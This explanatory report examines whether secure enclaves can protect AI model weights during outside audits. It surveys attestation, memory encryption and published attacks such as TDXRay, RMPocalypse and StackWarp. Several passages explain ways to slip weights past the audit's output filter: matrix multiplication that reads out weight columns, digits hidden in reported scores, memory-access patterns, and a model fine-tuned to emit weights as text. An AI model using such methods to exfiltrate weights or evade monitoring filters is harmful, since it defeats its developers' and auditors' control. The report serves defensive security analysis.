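# Attacks on Secure Enclaves and Whether AI Developers Can Trust Them with Model Weights During Audits

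## What is a secure enclave, and how would an auditor use one to study a model?

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Intel and AMD build enclaves into their server processors, and NVIDIA has extended the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large AI models. Enclaves let an organisation process private data on rented computers. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how Apple, WhatsApp and Google already use them to run AI services that aim to stop the company operating the service from reading what users type.

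In an audit, the enclave would hold the AI developer's model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so the developer wants nobody else to hold them, while an outside auditor wants to examine the model closely. An enclave could satisfy both if it keeps its contents secret from the people around the machine. Researchers have repeatedly broken the leading designs, so that condition needs examining.

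### Why auditors want access to a model's internals

Most outside audits of proprietary models have used black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with white-box access, which gives the auditor the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an output), its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output) and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further).

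Gradients let an auditor search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and using the results against them. Fine-tuning reveals abilities that safety training has only hidden, since a small number of harmful examples can undo the training almost entirely. Activations can help show that a model lacks a behavior, such as pandering to its user's politics. The auditor can check whether a classifier is able to tell from the model's internal state if the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If it can't, that is much better evidence that the model doesn't pander than finding no suspicious answers through black-box access.

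Many audits do not need white-box access or an enclave. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because its results reflect how the system will behave in use. It also warns that overly broad access can damage a company's competitive position or help bad actors find weaknesses. The case for white-box access is strongest when the auditor is looking for something that ordinary questions may never trigger, such as a backdoor or a dormant dangerous skill.

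Developers hesitate to share model weights because a copied file can't be recalled. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals* that a frontier model's weights represent a huge investment and may carry capabilities with military or criminal uses. They write that the evaluators who get direct access to weights tend to have deep ties to the developer and are often its own employees. A non-disclosure agreement lets the developer sue after a leak, but that helps little if a rival or a hostile state is already running the model.

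Casper and colleagues describe a middle position called "de facto white-box access," in which the auditor may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. An enclave is one way to provide this access.

### Isolation and memory encryption

On an ordinary rented server, a program called the hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and can read and change everything inside them. The host, the party that runs the machine, controls the hypervisor. An enclave is meant to work even if the host is hostile.

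Part of the protection is isolation, which the processor enforces whenever software accesses memory. AMD's version keeps a table with one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, recording which virtual machine owns the page and at what address it belongs. If the hypervisor tries to write to an enclave's page or swap one page for another, the access no longer matches the table and the processor raises a fault. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) traces several such attacks step by step to show where the check catches each one.

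Encryption provides the rest of the protection. Data stays unencrypted inside the processor package, because encrypting it on every cache access would be far too slow. When data leaves the package for the memory chips, the memory controller encrypts it with a key that no software can read, and decrypts it on the way back. Someone who pulls out a memory module should find only ciphertext.

The main products differ in how much they enclose. Intel SGX, the oldest, protects a single process, and programmers had to write software specially for it. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, usually called a confidential virtual machine. Existing AI software runs in one with little change, but there is more code inside the boundary, and any part of it may have bugs.

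Large models also need a GPU enclave, because they run too slowly on a CPU and the CPU's protection does not cover the GPU's own cores and memory. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured a slowdown of about 100 times on a CPU compared with a GPU. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing extends the protection to the GPU by giving it its own attestation and encrypting the data it exchanges with the CPU.

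### Measurement, attestation and the chain back to the chip maker

Isolation is of little use to a developer who cannot check remotely whether a machine is an enclave or what software is loaded on it. Measurement and attestation address this problem.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the enclave, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one byte of the input changes. On SEV-SNP a small security processor builds it page by page as the virtual machine loads:

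new digest = hash(old digest, page contents, page address, page type, permissions)

Each step includes the previous digest, so the final value depends on every page and the order in which the pages are loaded. The value covers only the starting state, not files the machine later reads from disk or code it downloads, unless the measured software checks them itself.

The measurement alone doesn't show what the software does, so Trask and colleagues rely on reproducible builds. The software's developers publish the source code and set up the build so that anyone who repeats it gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same measurement. An auditor who has read the source and rebuilt it knows which measurement to expect.

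In attestation, the chip signs a report of its measurements for a remote party to check. The report has room for 64 bytes set by software in the enclave. That software normally generates a fresh pair of keys and puts a hash of the public key there, together with a random number from the remote party. The random number lets the remote party rule out an old report, and the public key lets it encrypt data that only this enclave can decrypt.

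The verifier can trust the signature only if the attestation key that produced it belongs to a genuine chip. AMD derives that key from the firmware version and secrets fused into each processor at manufacture, and issues a certificate for it. An intermediate AMD key signs the certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate one. The verifier follows this chain up to a root key it already holds. Intel's white paper on TDX describes a chain that also ends at Intel. There, a special SGX enclave called the quoting enclave holds the attestation key and signs the reports, which Intel calls quotes, including those for TDX machines. A confidential virtual machine on TDX therefore depends on SGX to prove its identity, even if its owner never uses SGX for anything else.

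A valid report establishes that a specific software image started on a particular kind of chip with particular firmware, but not that the image is trustworthy. Asad and colleagues note that the hardware will measure and sign a backdoored image just as it would a clean one.

An enclave's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for its security guarantees to hold. In Trask and colleagues' design, the software part extends from the firmware through the operating system kernel and the container software to the audit application. Outsiders can rebuild most of this software, but the processor's microcode and the security processor's firmware are closed, so for those they have to trust Intel or AMD. The attestation report includes version numbers for these layers, so a careful verifier can at least refuse a machine whose firmware has known vulnerabilities.

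### Deterministic encryption, and the loss of freshness

The memory encryption on current server chips has a property that matters a great deal for the physical attacks later on. It is deterministic: the same data at the same address, under the same key, gives the same ciphertext every time. In outline the chip computes

ciphertext = E(plaintext ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is the AES cipher under the enclave's key, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and T is a mask calculated from the memory address. Because of T, equal values at two different addresses look different, and an attacker gains nothing by copying ciphertext from one place to another. But no term in the formula changes with time. Suppose a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 to one address (the ciphertexts are invented):

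| Write | Value | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 9f3a… |
| Second | 1 | 41c7… |
| Third | 0 | 9f3a… |

An observer without the key can see that the third value equals the first. If they know that the program always starts by clearing that address to 0, they can read the whole sequence. Intel (2026) acknowledges in a technical paper on memory protection that a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext repeatedly can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block in this way. Data with few possible values is most exposed. Wilke's dissertation on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP shows that an attacker can learn about the plaintext by watching such ciphertexts for changes.

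Freshness is the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written, not an older one replayed by an attacker. For example, the audit software might keep a count of how many more results the auditor may take out. Without freshness, an attacker who recorded the ciphertext when the count was 5 could put it back after the count reached 0. The old ciphertext would still decrypt correctly because the key and the address have not changed, and the auditor could take out five more results.

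Early SGX, on desktop chips, prevented this. It kept counters for the protected memory and arranged them in a tree whose top sat inside the processor, out of an attacker's reach. Checking a value meant fetching counters from several levels of the tree, which used memory bandwidth and slowed programs down. The tree also scaled badly. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that each added level lets the tree protect eight times as much memory. The survey *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) gives 128 megabytes as the desktop version's limit. Server SGX offers 512 gigabytes per processor, according to Intel's support pages. That is 4,096 times as much, so protecting it with the same kind of tree would take four more levels.

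Intel dropped the tree instead. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the server version still prevents tampering and replay by software, through access checks and a start-up search for overlapping addresses, but prevents neither by an attacker with access to the hardware. They add that data stays confidential from such an attacker only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once and not while the data is changing. TDX can attach a short check value to each line of memory, which catches crude tampering, but Intel's 2026 paper still lists no protection against physical replay in that mode.

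AI developers had little choice but to accept the loss of freshness, because the design change that removed it also made room for language models. Even a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters compressed to four bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly thirty times as much memory as the desktop enclaves could protect.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor rents a server with a confidential virtual machine and a GPU enclave from a cloud company, and a developer agrees to let the auditor test a model on it. The steps below combine the protocols of Trask and colleagues and of Schnabl and colleagues with the key-release design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

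1. Both parties agree on the code. They read the software that will load the model, run the tests and filter the results, and each builds it independently to get the expected measurement. Where one side's code is itself a trade secret, Trask and colleagues let it black out passages, on condition that the hidden parts call only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data over the network. The auditor can develop the tests against a mock model.

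2. The enclave starts. The host loads the agreed image and the chip measures it. The developer's weights can already be on the machine at this point, since they are encrypted and the key is elsewhere. Whoever rents the server can switch the enclave off but should have no other special power over it.

3. The enclave attests. It generates its fresh key pair, and the chip signs a report containing the measurement and the hash of the public key. Developer and auditor each check the signature, the certificate chain, the firmware versions and the measurement.

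4. The key server releases the weights key. The key server is a service, normally under the developer's control, that holds the key to the encrypted weights. Once it has accepted the attestation, it encrypts the weights key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. The software inside unlocks the weights. **This is the step at which the developer commits its trust.**

5. The auditor's tests run. The auditor has sent them in encrypted form, after making the same checks, so the developer does not get to read them either. Inside the enclave the tests can use activations and gradients or fine-tune a copy of the model.

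6. Only approved results leave. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues the audit code outputs a single aggregated result, and the chip signs a statement tying it to the hashes of the model, the code and the test data. The enclave then shuts down, and its memory key disappears with it.

White-box tests make it harder to release results without exposing the weights. A benchmark score reveals almost nothing about the weights, but an auditor studying a model's internals wants more detailed output. Casper and colleagues warn that some seemingly harmless quantities, such as the products of weights and activations, may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. An enclave can't prevent this, because it runs the agreed code even if that code releases too much.

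Speed is a smaller obstacle than it was. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) judged that the technique needed significant efficiency improvements before it could work for frontier models. In June, Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when the model was answering prompts and by 10 to 13% in training, which is the closer guide to how much it would slow fine-tuning. With badly configured software, the reduction was 30 to 40%. The study did not test models spread across many servers, as the largest models must be.

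If the developer withdraws before the fourth step, it has exposed only ciphertext. After that step, the weights exist in usable form on hardware that somebody else holds, and no later check can undo this. The key server therefore deserves as much care as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that the cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there could grant themselves the key by editing a policy. A key server on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer must then write the attestation checks correctly. Repeating the audit on a second brand of enclave makes the results more believable, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, but it also puts the weights in two enclaves, and breaking either one is enough to leak them.

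Sources disagree about whom the developer is trusting at that point. Trask and colleagues write that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the enclave. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP also relies on whoever physically holds the running machine not to tamper with the hardware. In a commercial cloud, that is usually the company running the hypervisor, which SEV-SNP is designed not to trust. A host with physical access and the right equipment might be able to defeat the enclave without AMD's help. Asad and colleagues' account fits the hardware better, because SEV-SNP encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext every time and does not protect against physical replay.

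## Who could attack an audit enclave, and which attacks do chip makers promise to stop?

Who the developer has to trust depends on who runs the machine. An audit enclave can sit in the developer's own data centre, in a commercial cloud, or in a facility run by the auditor or a neutral body. Whoever hosts the machine controls the hypervisor and firmware settings, and their staff can open the server.

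| Where the enclave runs | Who controls the host software | Who can touch the machine | What an attack by the host threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's data centre | The developer | The developer's staff | The auditor's tests, and the honesty of the results |
| Commercial cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company's staff and contractors | The weights and the tests |
| Auditor's or neutral facility | The auditor or neutral body | Its staff | The weights, and also the tests if a neutral body hosts |

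A developer that hosts the audit already has the weights, but by breaking the enclave it could learn the auditor's tests and train its next model to pass them. Test questions also leak into training by accident. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in the training of roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has mostly overlooked evaluators' privacy, and that without this privacy outsiders have trouble trusting an evaluation's independence or its results.

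In the trial that Trask and colleagues report, auditors tested a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google therefore developed the model, hosted the enclave and took part in checking it. A weakness in the enclave would mainly have put the auditors' unpublished questions at risk.

If anyone else hosts, the same weakness threatens the weights. A commercial cloud host may even be a rival, since some cloud companies build frontier models. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, describes two versions of a neutral host. In one, both sides trust the host to keep the model and the test questions private. In the other, the host runs an enclave, and each side encrypts its material so that only the enclave can open it. A neutral host has less reason to steal than a competitor,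 but its staff have the same powers over the machine, and an intelligence service could recruit one of them.

After a leak, an auditor can write new questions with some effort, but a developer can't recall its weights. Attacks that need the host's powers are therefore a reason for a developer not to send its weights to somebody else's machine. They are a much weaker reason to refuse an audit in its own data centre, because an intruder with those powers there has already broken into a place where the developer keeps weights.

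### Four kinds of attacker

**A remote outsider** has no account on the machine and must get in over the network, usually with stolen credentials or through a software bug. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) treats the theft of evaluators' credentials as a risk with every kind of access. Its example comes from a field other than auditing. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large volumes of customer data.

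Attackers could also use outdated permissions. A developer might retire an enclave image because it has a security flaw but forget to remove its measurement from the key server's approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could then start the retired image, which would still produce a genuine attestation, and exploit the flaw to obtain the key to the weights.

**A malicious host administrator** may be a rogue employee, an outsider who has broken into the host, or the hosting company itself. According to Asad and colleagues, this attacker can read and write the host's memory, choose which physical pages the enclave receives, inject interrupts, pause or copy the virtual machine, and control the devices it uses. These powers would completely compromise an ordinary server. Isolation and memory encryption are meant to stop this attacker, though an administrator can still switch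 the enclave off and watch its behavior from outside.

**Someone with physical access** can use tools that no administrator has, such as an interposer that monitors traffic between the processor and memory. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers behind one such attack said it could be carried out by rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement, or anyone who tampers with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. Those who tamper with the modules before delivery would not need to enter the data centre.

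Physical access may not be enough by itself. TEE.fail, an interposer attack from 2025, also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A lone technician would therefore also need an administrator's powers, which a hosting company has along with physical access.

**The auditor** is a different problem, because the auditor's code runs inside the enclave.

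### Why isolation does not protect the weights from the auditor's code

The hardware checks whether a memory access comes from inside or outside the enclave. The auditor's code runs inside, so the processor decrypts the weights for it just as it does for the developer's own software. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because it confirms only that the agreed code has loaded. The operating system within the enclave can keep programs apart, but white-box tests need to work on the weights, so it has to give those tests access. Trask and colleagues point out that protecting a virtual machine from the cloud provider does not protect two users of that machine from each other.

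The defence is for both parties to approve the code at the start of the audit. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial between the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic in which each party could approve or deny every computation. When the auditor hides part of its code, Trask and colleagues' list of allowed operations must also exclude any that leak the developer's intellectual property.

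It is fairly easy to list the operations that use the network. It is much harder to list the ones that leak intellectual property, because leakage depends on how the code uses an operation. Take matrix multiplication, which every language model performs constantly. Let W be the matrix of weights in one layer, and let eᵢ be a vector with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Then

W eᵢ = column i of W

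so a single harmless-looking multiplication returns a column of the weights. Code that repeats this for every i has the whole layer, and has called nothing that a reviewer would think to forbid.

The secrecy of the weights then depends on the filter that decides which results may leave the enclave. A permitted result could still contain part of the weights. For example, if a test reports a score of 0.8317, the first two digits might be the true result and the last two a fragment of the weights. Rounding the score to two decimal places would remove the hidden digits, but white-box tests need more detailed output than that.

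Even an honest auditor poses a risk, because an intruder on the auditor's computers could alter the test code before both sides approve it. Developers also have a precedent for worrying about honest partners. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protections. An enclave is meant to prevent such leaks, because the researchers never receive a file, but it does so only if the code inside works as intended.

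Fine-tuning exposes the weights more than an audit that only sends prompts. Prompts can go through a narrow interface, so the auditor's code never has to access the weights. Fine-tuning code repeatedly reads the weights, computes gradients and writes changes back. Hurel and colleagues treat write access to a model's internals as separate from read access. The risks they describe include hidden backdoors and altered safety controls, which, unlike a jailbreak, persist for every later user.

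In an audit, the altered copy should be erased when the enclave shuts down, so those risks matter only if the developer uses that copy. The greater danger is that harmful or secret information leaves the enclave before then. Once fine-tuning has removed a model's safety training, the model may answer dangerous questions, and the auditor may receive the answers. Hostile training code could also, in principle, turn pieces of the original weights into training examples and teach the model to output them disguised as ordinary text, which a filter on the model's answers might not detect.

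Fine-tuning also requires more software, which brings more bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in a library such as PyTorch, or in the code that parses incoming data, could let an attacker take over the enclave from within. An auditor who supplies the training data is well placed to exploit such a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design excludes fine-tuning and interpretability research, and it requires the program in the enclave to use the weights only as strictly necessary to run the model. A white-box audit can't follow that rule because its purpose is to examine the weights in other ways.

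*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a middle layer consisting of an interface that gives the auditor measurements from inside the model but never the raw parameters, and a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract. According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production. The interface is still a design and has yet to be built and tested.

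This threat remains if the audit moves to the developer's own data centre, because the auditor's code can still read the weights there. But the developer then controls the network connection, so it can cap how much encrypted output leaves, even though it can't read that output.

### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA promise

Each chip maker publishes a threat model, which describes the attacks its product is designed to stop. The company often issues no fix for an attack outside that model, even if the attack works well.

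All three companies say they defend against attacks from the host's software. Intel describes TDX as designed to protect virtual machines from unauthorised access, "even by the system software that manages them." AMD designed its technology to protect against a hostile hypervisor. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises technology that "preserves the confidentiality and integrity of AI models" on its recent GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) lists the attacks this covers: controlling the host, tampering with traffic between CPU and GPU, replacing the GPU's firmware, and detaching the GPU and reattaching it.

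These are design goals, not warranties. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) says each description "must be interpreted as a goal that AMD strived to achieve." The designs also don't guarantee availability, so a host can always stop an audit, which is inconvenient but doesn't reveal the weights.

Chip makers mostly don't promise to stop physical attacks on a running machine. After the TEE.fail attack, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, "since physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP." Intel likewise kept to its "previous out of scope statement" in *TEE.fail* (2025). In its technical paper on memory protection, Intel rates confidentiality against physical attackers as "partial" and protection against tampering by them as partial at best.

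NVIDIA seems to exclude fewer physical attacks from its protection, based on Gu and colleagues' description. It excludes sophisticated ones, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which would probably destroy the chip. But NVIDIA's protection works only together with a CPU enclave from a company such as Intel or AMD. That enclave handles the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has the authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who compromises it also undermines the GPU's protection. A developer who rents NVIDIA hardware is therefore also exposed to the physical attacks that the CPU's maker excludes.

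After another interposer attack, Intel recommended running servers in secure physical environments and choosing cloud providers with independent physical security, The Hacker News (2025) reported. This is sensible advice, but it relies on locks and guards to stop attacks that the chip does not, and in a cloud or an auditor's facility, someone other than the developer employs the guards. In a report on securing model weights, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND goes further and calls for enclaves that themselves include protection against physical attacks for the models whose theft would be most dangerous. Neither Intel nor AMD currently promises full protection of that kind.

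Side channels are harder to classify because an attacker may need only the host's software, which the companies say they defend against. A copy of AMD's threat table on the software-indexing site Rust Digger shows no protection against a host that tracks an enclave's activity through page tables or the processor's cache or performance counters. Google also left out attacks that leak memory access patterns when it examined version 1.5 of Intel's TDX software, "despite the known risk."

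In 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German security institute CISPA and Google published an attack of this type called TDXRay, which lets a malicious host trace which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) attributes the leak to "architecturally permitted observation" of shared hardware and recommends fixing it in the software inside the enclave. The researchers built the attack for Intel's chips but also sent their paper to AMD. AMD replied in its *TDXRay* (2026) that all the techniques were "already known, documented, and out-of-scope behaviors" under its threat model, and that the paper revealed no new vulnerability in its products.

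AMD advised programmers to use constant-time algorithms, which take the same time whatever the secret is, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. A developer can follow this advice in its own code but can't count on a hostile auditor to follow it. If the auditor also runs the host, or has an accomplice there, the auditor's code could deliberately access memory in a pattern that encodes the weights while the host records the pattern. Nothing would pass through the results filter, so the developer's best chance of catching the leak would be to spot the pattern when reviewing the code, which is much harder than spotting a network call.

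## What can a hostile host do to an enclave by software alone?

A hostile host can attack an enclave without opening the server. In some attacks, the host uses its control of scheduling, memory and interrupts to watch the enclave and infer its secrets. Other attacks make the enclave malfunction, and the worst of these let the host read everything inside, including any model weights.

### Watching which memory the enclave uses

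The TDXRay attack on Intel TDX, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), traces an enclave's memory use at two levels of detail.

The coarser level is the page, which is 4 kilobytes of memory. Intel gives the host commands to block and unblock an enclave's pages because the host needs them for routine memory management. Hornetz and colleagues blocked every page they wanted to monitor. When the enclave tried to use one, the processor paused the enclave and reported the page to the host. The host unblocked only that page, let the enclave run until it needed another, and repeated the process. This produced a list of pages in the order the enclave used them.

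The finer level is the 64-byte cache line. The cache holds recently used data close to the processor, and the host and the enclave share it. A host that tries to read TDX memory gets only zeros, but the time the attempt takes depends on whether the enclave has read or written that line. Trying to read an unused line took about 350 clock cycles. On one of the three chips tested, the attempt took over 150 cycles longer if the enclave had read the line, and longer still if it had written to it.

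Hornetz and colleagues tested the method on an old version of AES encryption that OpenSSL now disables by default because it is known to leak. Two variants of the method that don't rely on timing recovered part of the first byte of the key in every run, in 89 and 170 milliseconds on average.

Language models have a similar weakness. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces and looks up each piece's number in a table. Each entry has its own place in memory, so the sequence of lookups reveals the text. From a single recording of these lookups, Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. A GPU enclave doesn't prevent this, because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary, which is often public, but not its weights.

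In an audit, those prompts are the auditor's tests, so TDXRay mainly threatens the auditor. The attack may also be harder during an audit. The researchers first sent the model their own prompts to learn where each table entry was in memory. The host could not do this if the enclave accepted only the auditor's encrypted tests, although the host might find the table some other way.

Hornetz and colleagues told Intel and several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, about the attack in November 2025. They also built a tokenizer for Llama 3.2 that accesses memory in the same pattern for every prompt. It runs more slowly, but they consider the slowdown acceptable. It doesn't protect other programs in the enclave, and removing the cache leak itself would require new hardware.

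### Single steps, counters and repeated ciphertexts

The host can make the enclave run one instruction at a time by interrupting it often enough. This technique, called single-stepping, makes other measurements much more precise. Intel tries to prevent single-stepping on TDX. If an interrupt arrives suspiciously soon after the enclave starts running, the TDX software lets the enclave run a random number of instructions before the host regains control.

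TDXdown, a 2024 attack, fooled this check by slowing the processor's clock so that a single instruction seemed to take a normal amount of time. Intel strengthened the check in version 1.5.06 of the TDX software. Researchers then ran their own enclave on the same machine to learn how the new check would behave. This let them single-step with more than 99.99% accuracy, better than without any defence.

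The host can also get information from performance counters, which count processor events, such as branches taken, to help engineers find slow code. On SEV-SNP, the host could read these counters while an enclave was running. CounterSEVeillance (2025) single-stepped a program and read the counters after each instruction to see how it branched. Some of those branches depended on a secret key, and the attack recovered a 4,096-bit RSA key from one signature in under eight minutes. AMD's Zen 5 chips can give an enclave private counters, but older chips can't.

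Host software has also exploited AMD's deterministic encryption. Each time an enclave hands control to the host, the processor saves the enclave's registers in encrypted form at a fixed address. CipherLeaks (2021) compared these ciphertexts over time to see when a register returned to an earlier value. This was enough to recover RSA and ECDSA private keys from OpenSSL. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, but the register values still depended on the key.

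AMD changed how Zen 3 saves registers, but ordinary memory remained exposed. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) lists ciphertext attacks among those that AMD has not mitigated and that software inside the enclave has to defend against. But Zen 5 has an option that hides the ciphertext from the host's software. TDX already returns a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext when the host tries to read an enclave's memory.

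All of these methods recover small secrets, but a small secret may be enough to get the weights. In the audit described earlier, the key server encrypts the weights key with the enclave's public key. A host that learned the matching private key could decrypt the weights key and then use it to decrypt the weights.

### Corrupting the enclave with interrupts and old data

Enclaves are also supposed to prevent the host from changing what the software inside does. Two attacks from 2024, Heckler and WeSee, used interrupts to get around this protection. Interrupts are signals that make a processor stop its current work and run a special routine. The host must deliver some of them for the virtual machine to function.

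Heckler sent an interrupt that Linux normally treats as a program's request for a system service. Handling it changed a register that the interrupted program was still using. If the register held the result of a security check, the program could then act on a false result.

WeSee abused a signal specific to AMD's enclaves, which the enclave uses when an operation requires the host's help. The host forged the reason for the signal, which made the enclave's own software copy data to or from the memory it shares with the host. Zhang and colleagues report that both attacks have since been mitigated.

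In CacheWarp, an attack disclosed in 2023, the host discarded data the enclave had just written before the data reached memory, so the enclave continued with older values. The attack did not require an interrupt routine to misbehave. AMD fixed the flaw on Zen 3 with an update to the microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. Zen 4 chips are not vulnerable.

### Taking over AMD's page-ownership table

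AMD's main defence against tampering by the host is a table that records who owns each page of memory. Each entry is 16 bytes, so a server with 4 terabytes of memory needs a 16-gigabyte table, which is far too large to fit inside the processor. AMD therefore keeps the table in ordinary memory and protects it with entries that mark the table's own pages as closed to the host.

However, the table can't protect itself until it is set up, so a temporary barrier blocks the host from writing to the table's memory while the security processor fills it in at start-up. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) found that the barrier blocks writes on their way to memory but not writes still waiting in the processor's cache. A hostile host can leave a write in the cache during set-up and let it through after the barrier comes down. The table's own checks are active by then, but they miss this write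 because they apply before data enters the cache.

According to the *RMPocalypse* website, a single 8-byte write is enough for the attack if it changes the entry that protects the table itself. The attack works every time, and the researchers confirmed it on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

Once it controls the table, the host can alter the page where the security processor keeps an enclave's settings. One setting is debug mode, in which the security processor decrypts the enclave's memory for the host on request. The attestation report shows whether debug mode is on, so a developer's key server can refuse an enclave that has it on. **But the host can turn debug mode on after attestation has succeeded and the weights are inside.** Altering the same page also lets the host forge the measurement in an attestation report.

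*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacks the same table in a different way. AMD's processors consist of several smaller chips joined by an interconnect, whose routing rules determine whether a request goes to memory or to a device. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets some of these rules and should then have them locked. The researchers modified the firmware to leave the rules unlocked, then diverted the security processor's writes so that they never reached the table. The security processor reported a successful set-up, but the table still contained whatever the host had put there.

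To turn on debug mode, the attackers had to change an encrypted setting they could not read. They overwrote the ciphertext with different values until it decrypted to the setting they needed, which had a 50% chance of working on each attempt. Over 1,006 trials, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The enclave couldn't detect the failed attempts.

Fabricked requires control of the start-up firmware as well as the hypervisor. A rogue administrator may not have that control, but the company that owns the server does. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to stop the attack.

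A third attack, *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde), followed within weeks. The researchers got the security processor to write to internal devices that the host had no permission to change, and used this to switch off a check that stops devices such as network cards from accessing enclave memory. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds on Zen 4 and Zen 5, and also gave them debug access. They regard Fabricked and BREAKFAST as examples of a wider weakness, in which the host can reconfigure the interconnect that the enclave depends on.

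### StackWarp: from a misplaced pointer to a stolen key

StackWarp exploits a much smaller fault, which makes it a good example of how such attacks work. A program keeps its temporary values, and the addresses to return to after each function, in an area of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer tracks the top of the stack and moves by 8 bytes each time the program adds a value. To save time, a processor circuit called the stack engine keeps a running total of these moves so that the pointer doesn't need a separate update for each one.

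Many processors can run two threads on one core at once, a feature called simultaneous multithreading (SMT). Zhang and colleagues flipped processor settings on one thread while testing for errors in an enclave on the other. They found an undocumented setting that turns the stack engine on and off for both threads without properly synchronizing them.

If the host turns the engine off at the right moment, the running total is left over. When the host turns it back on, the processor adds the leftover amount, Δ, to the pointer of whatever program is then running:

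new stack pointer = old stack pointer ± Δ

For example, the host first turns the engine off while running its own code, which pushes two values onto the stack. The values reach memory, but the stack pointer doesn't move, leaving a 16-byte change unapplied. The host then runs the enclave on the same thread and turns the engine back on. The enclave's stack pointer jumps by 16 bytes, so its software reads the wrong value or return address from the stack.

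The largest single shift Zhang and colleagues measured was 640 bytes. In 100 attempts, 92 changed the pointer at exactly the intended instruction, and none crashed the enclave or the host. They used single-stepping, page tracking and performance counters to find the right instruction. So the side channels that chip makers leave software developers to defend against also help an attacker aim attacks that the chip makers do promise to stop.

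#### Which processors are affected

Zhang and colleagues found the synchronisation fault in every Zen generation from 1 to 5. AMD confirms that server chips from Zen 3, 4 and 5 are affected, but its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists those from Zen 1 and Zen 2 as unaffected, probably because SEV-SNP began with Zen 3. Exploiting the fault requires administrator rights, and an administrator on an ordinary server already controls the virtual machines. The fault is therefore a security flaw only when an enclave is supposed to keep the administrator out.

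#### What the researchers demonstrated

The first demonstration recovered an RSA private key. RSA relies on a public number N that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. To save time, many programs calculate a signature in two halves, one for each prime, and then combine them. If a fault spoils only the half for p, the attacker can compare the faulty signature with a correct one for the same message:

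q = greatest common divisor of (correct signature − faulty signature) and N

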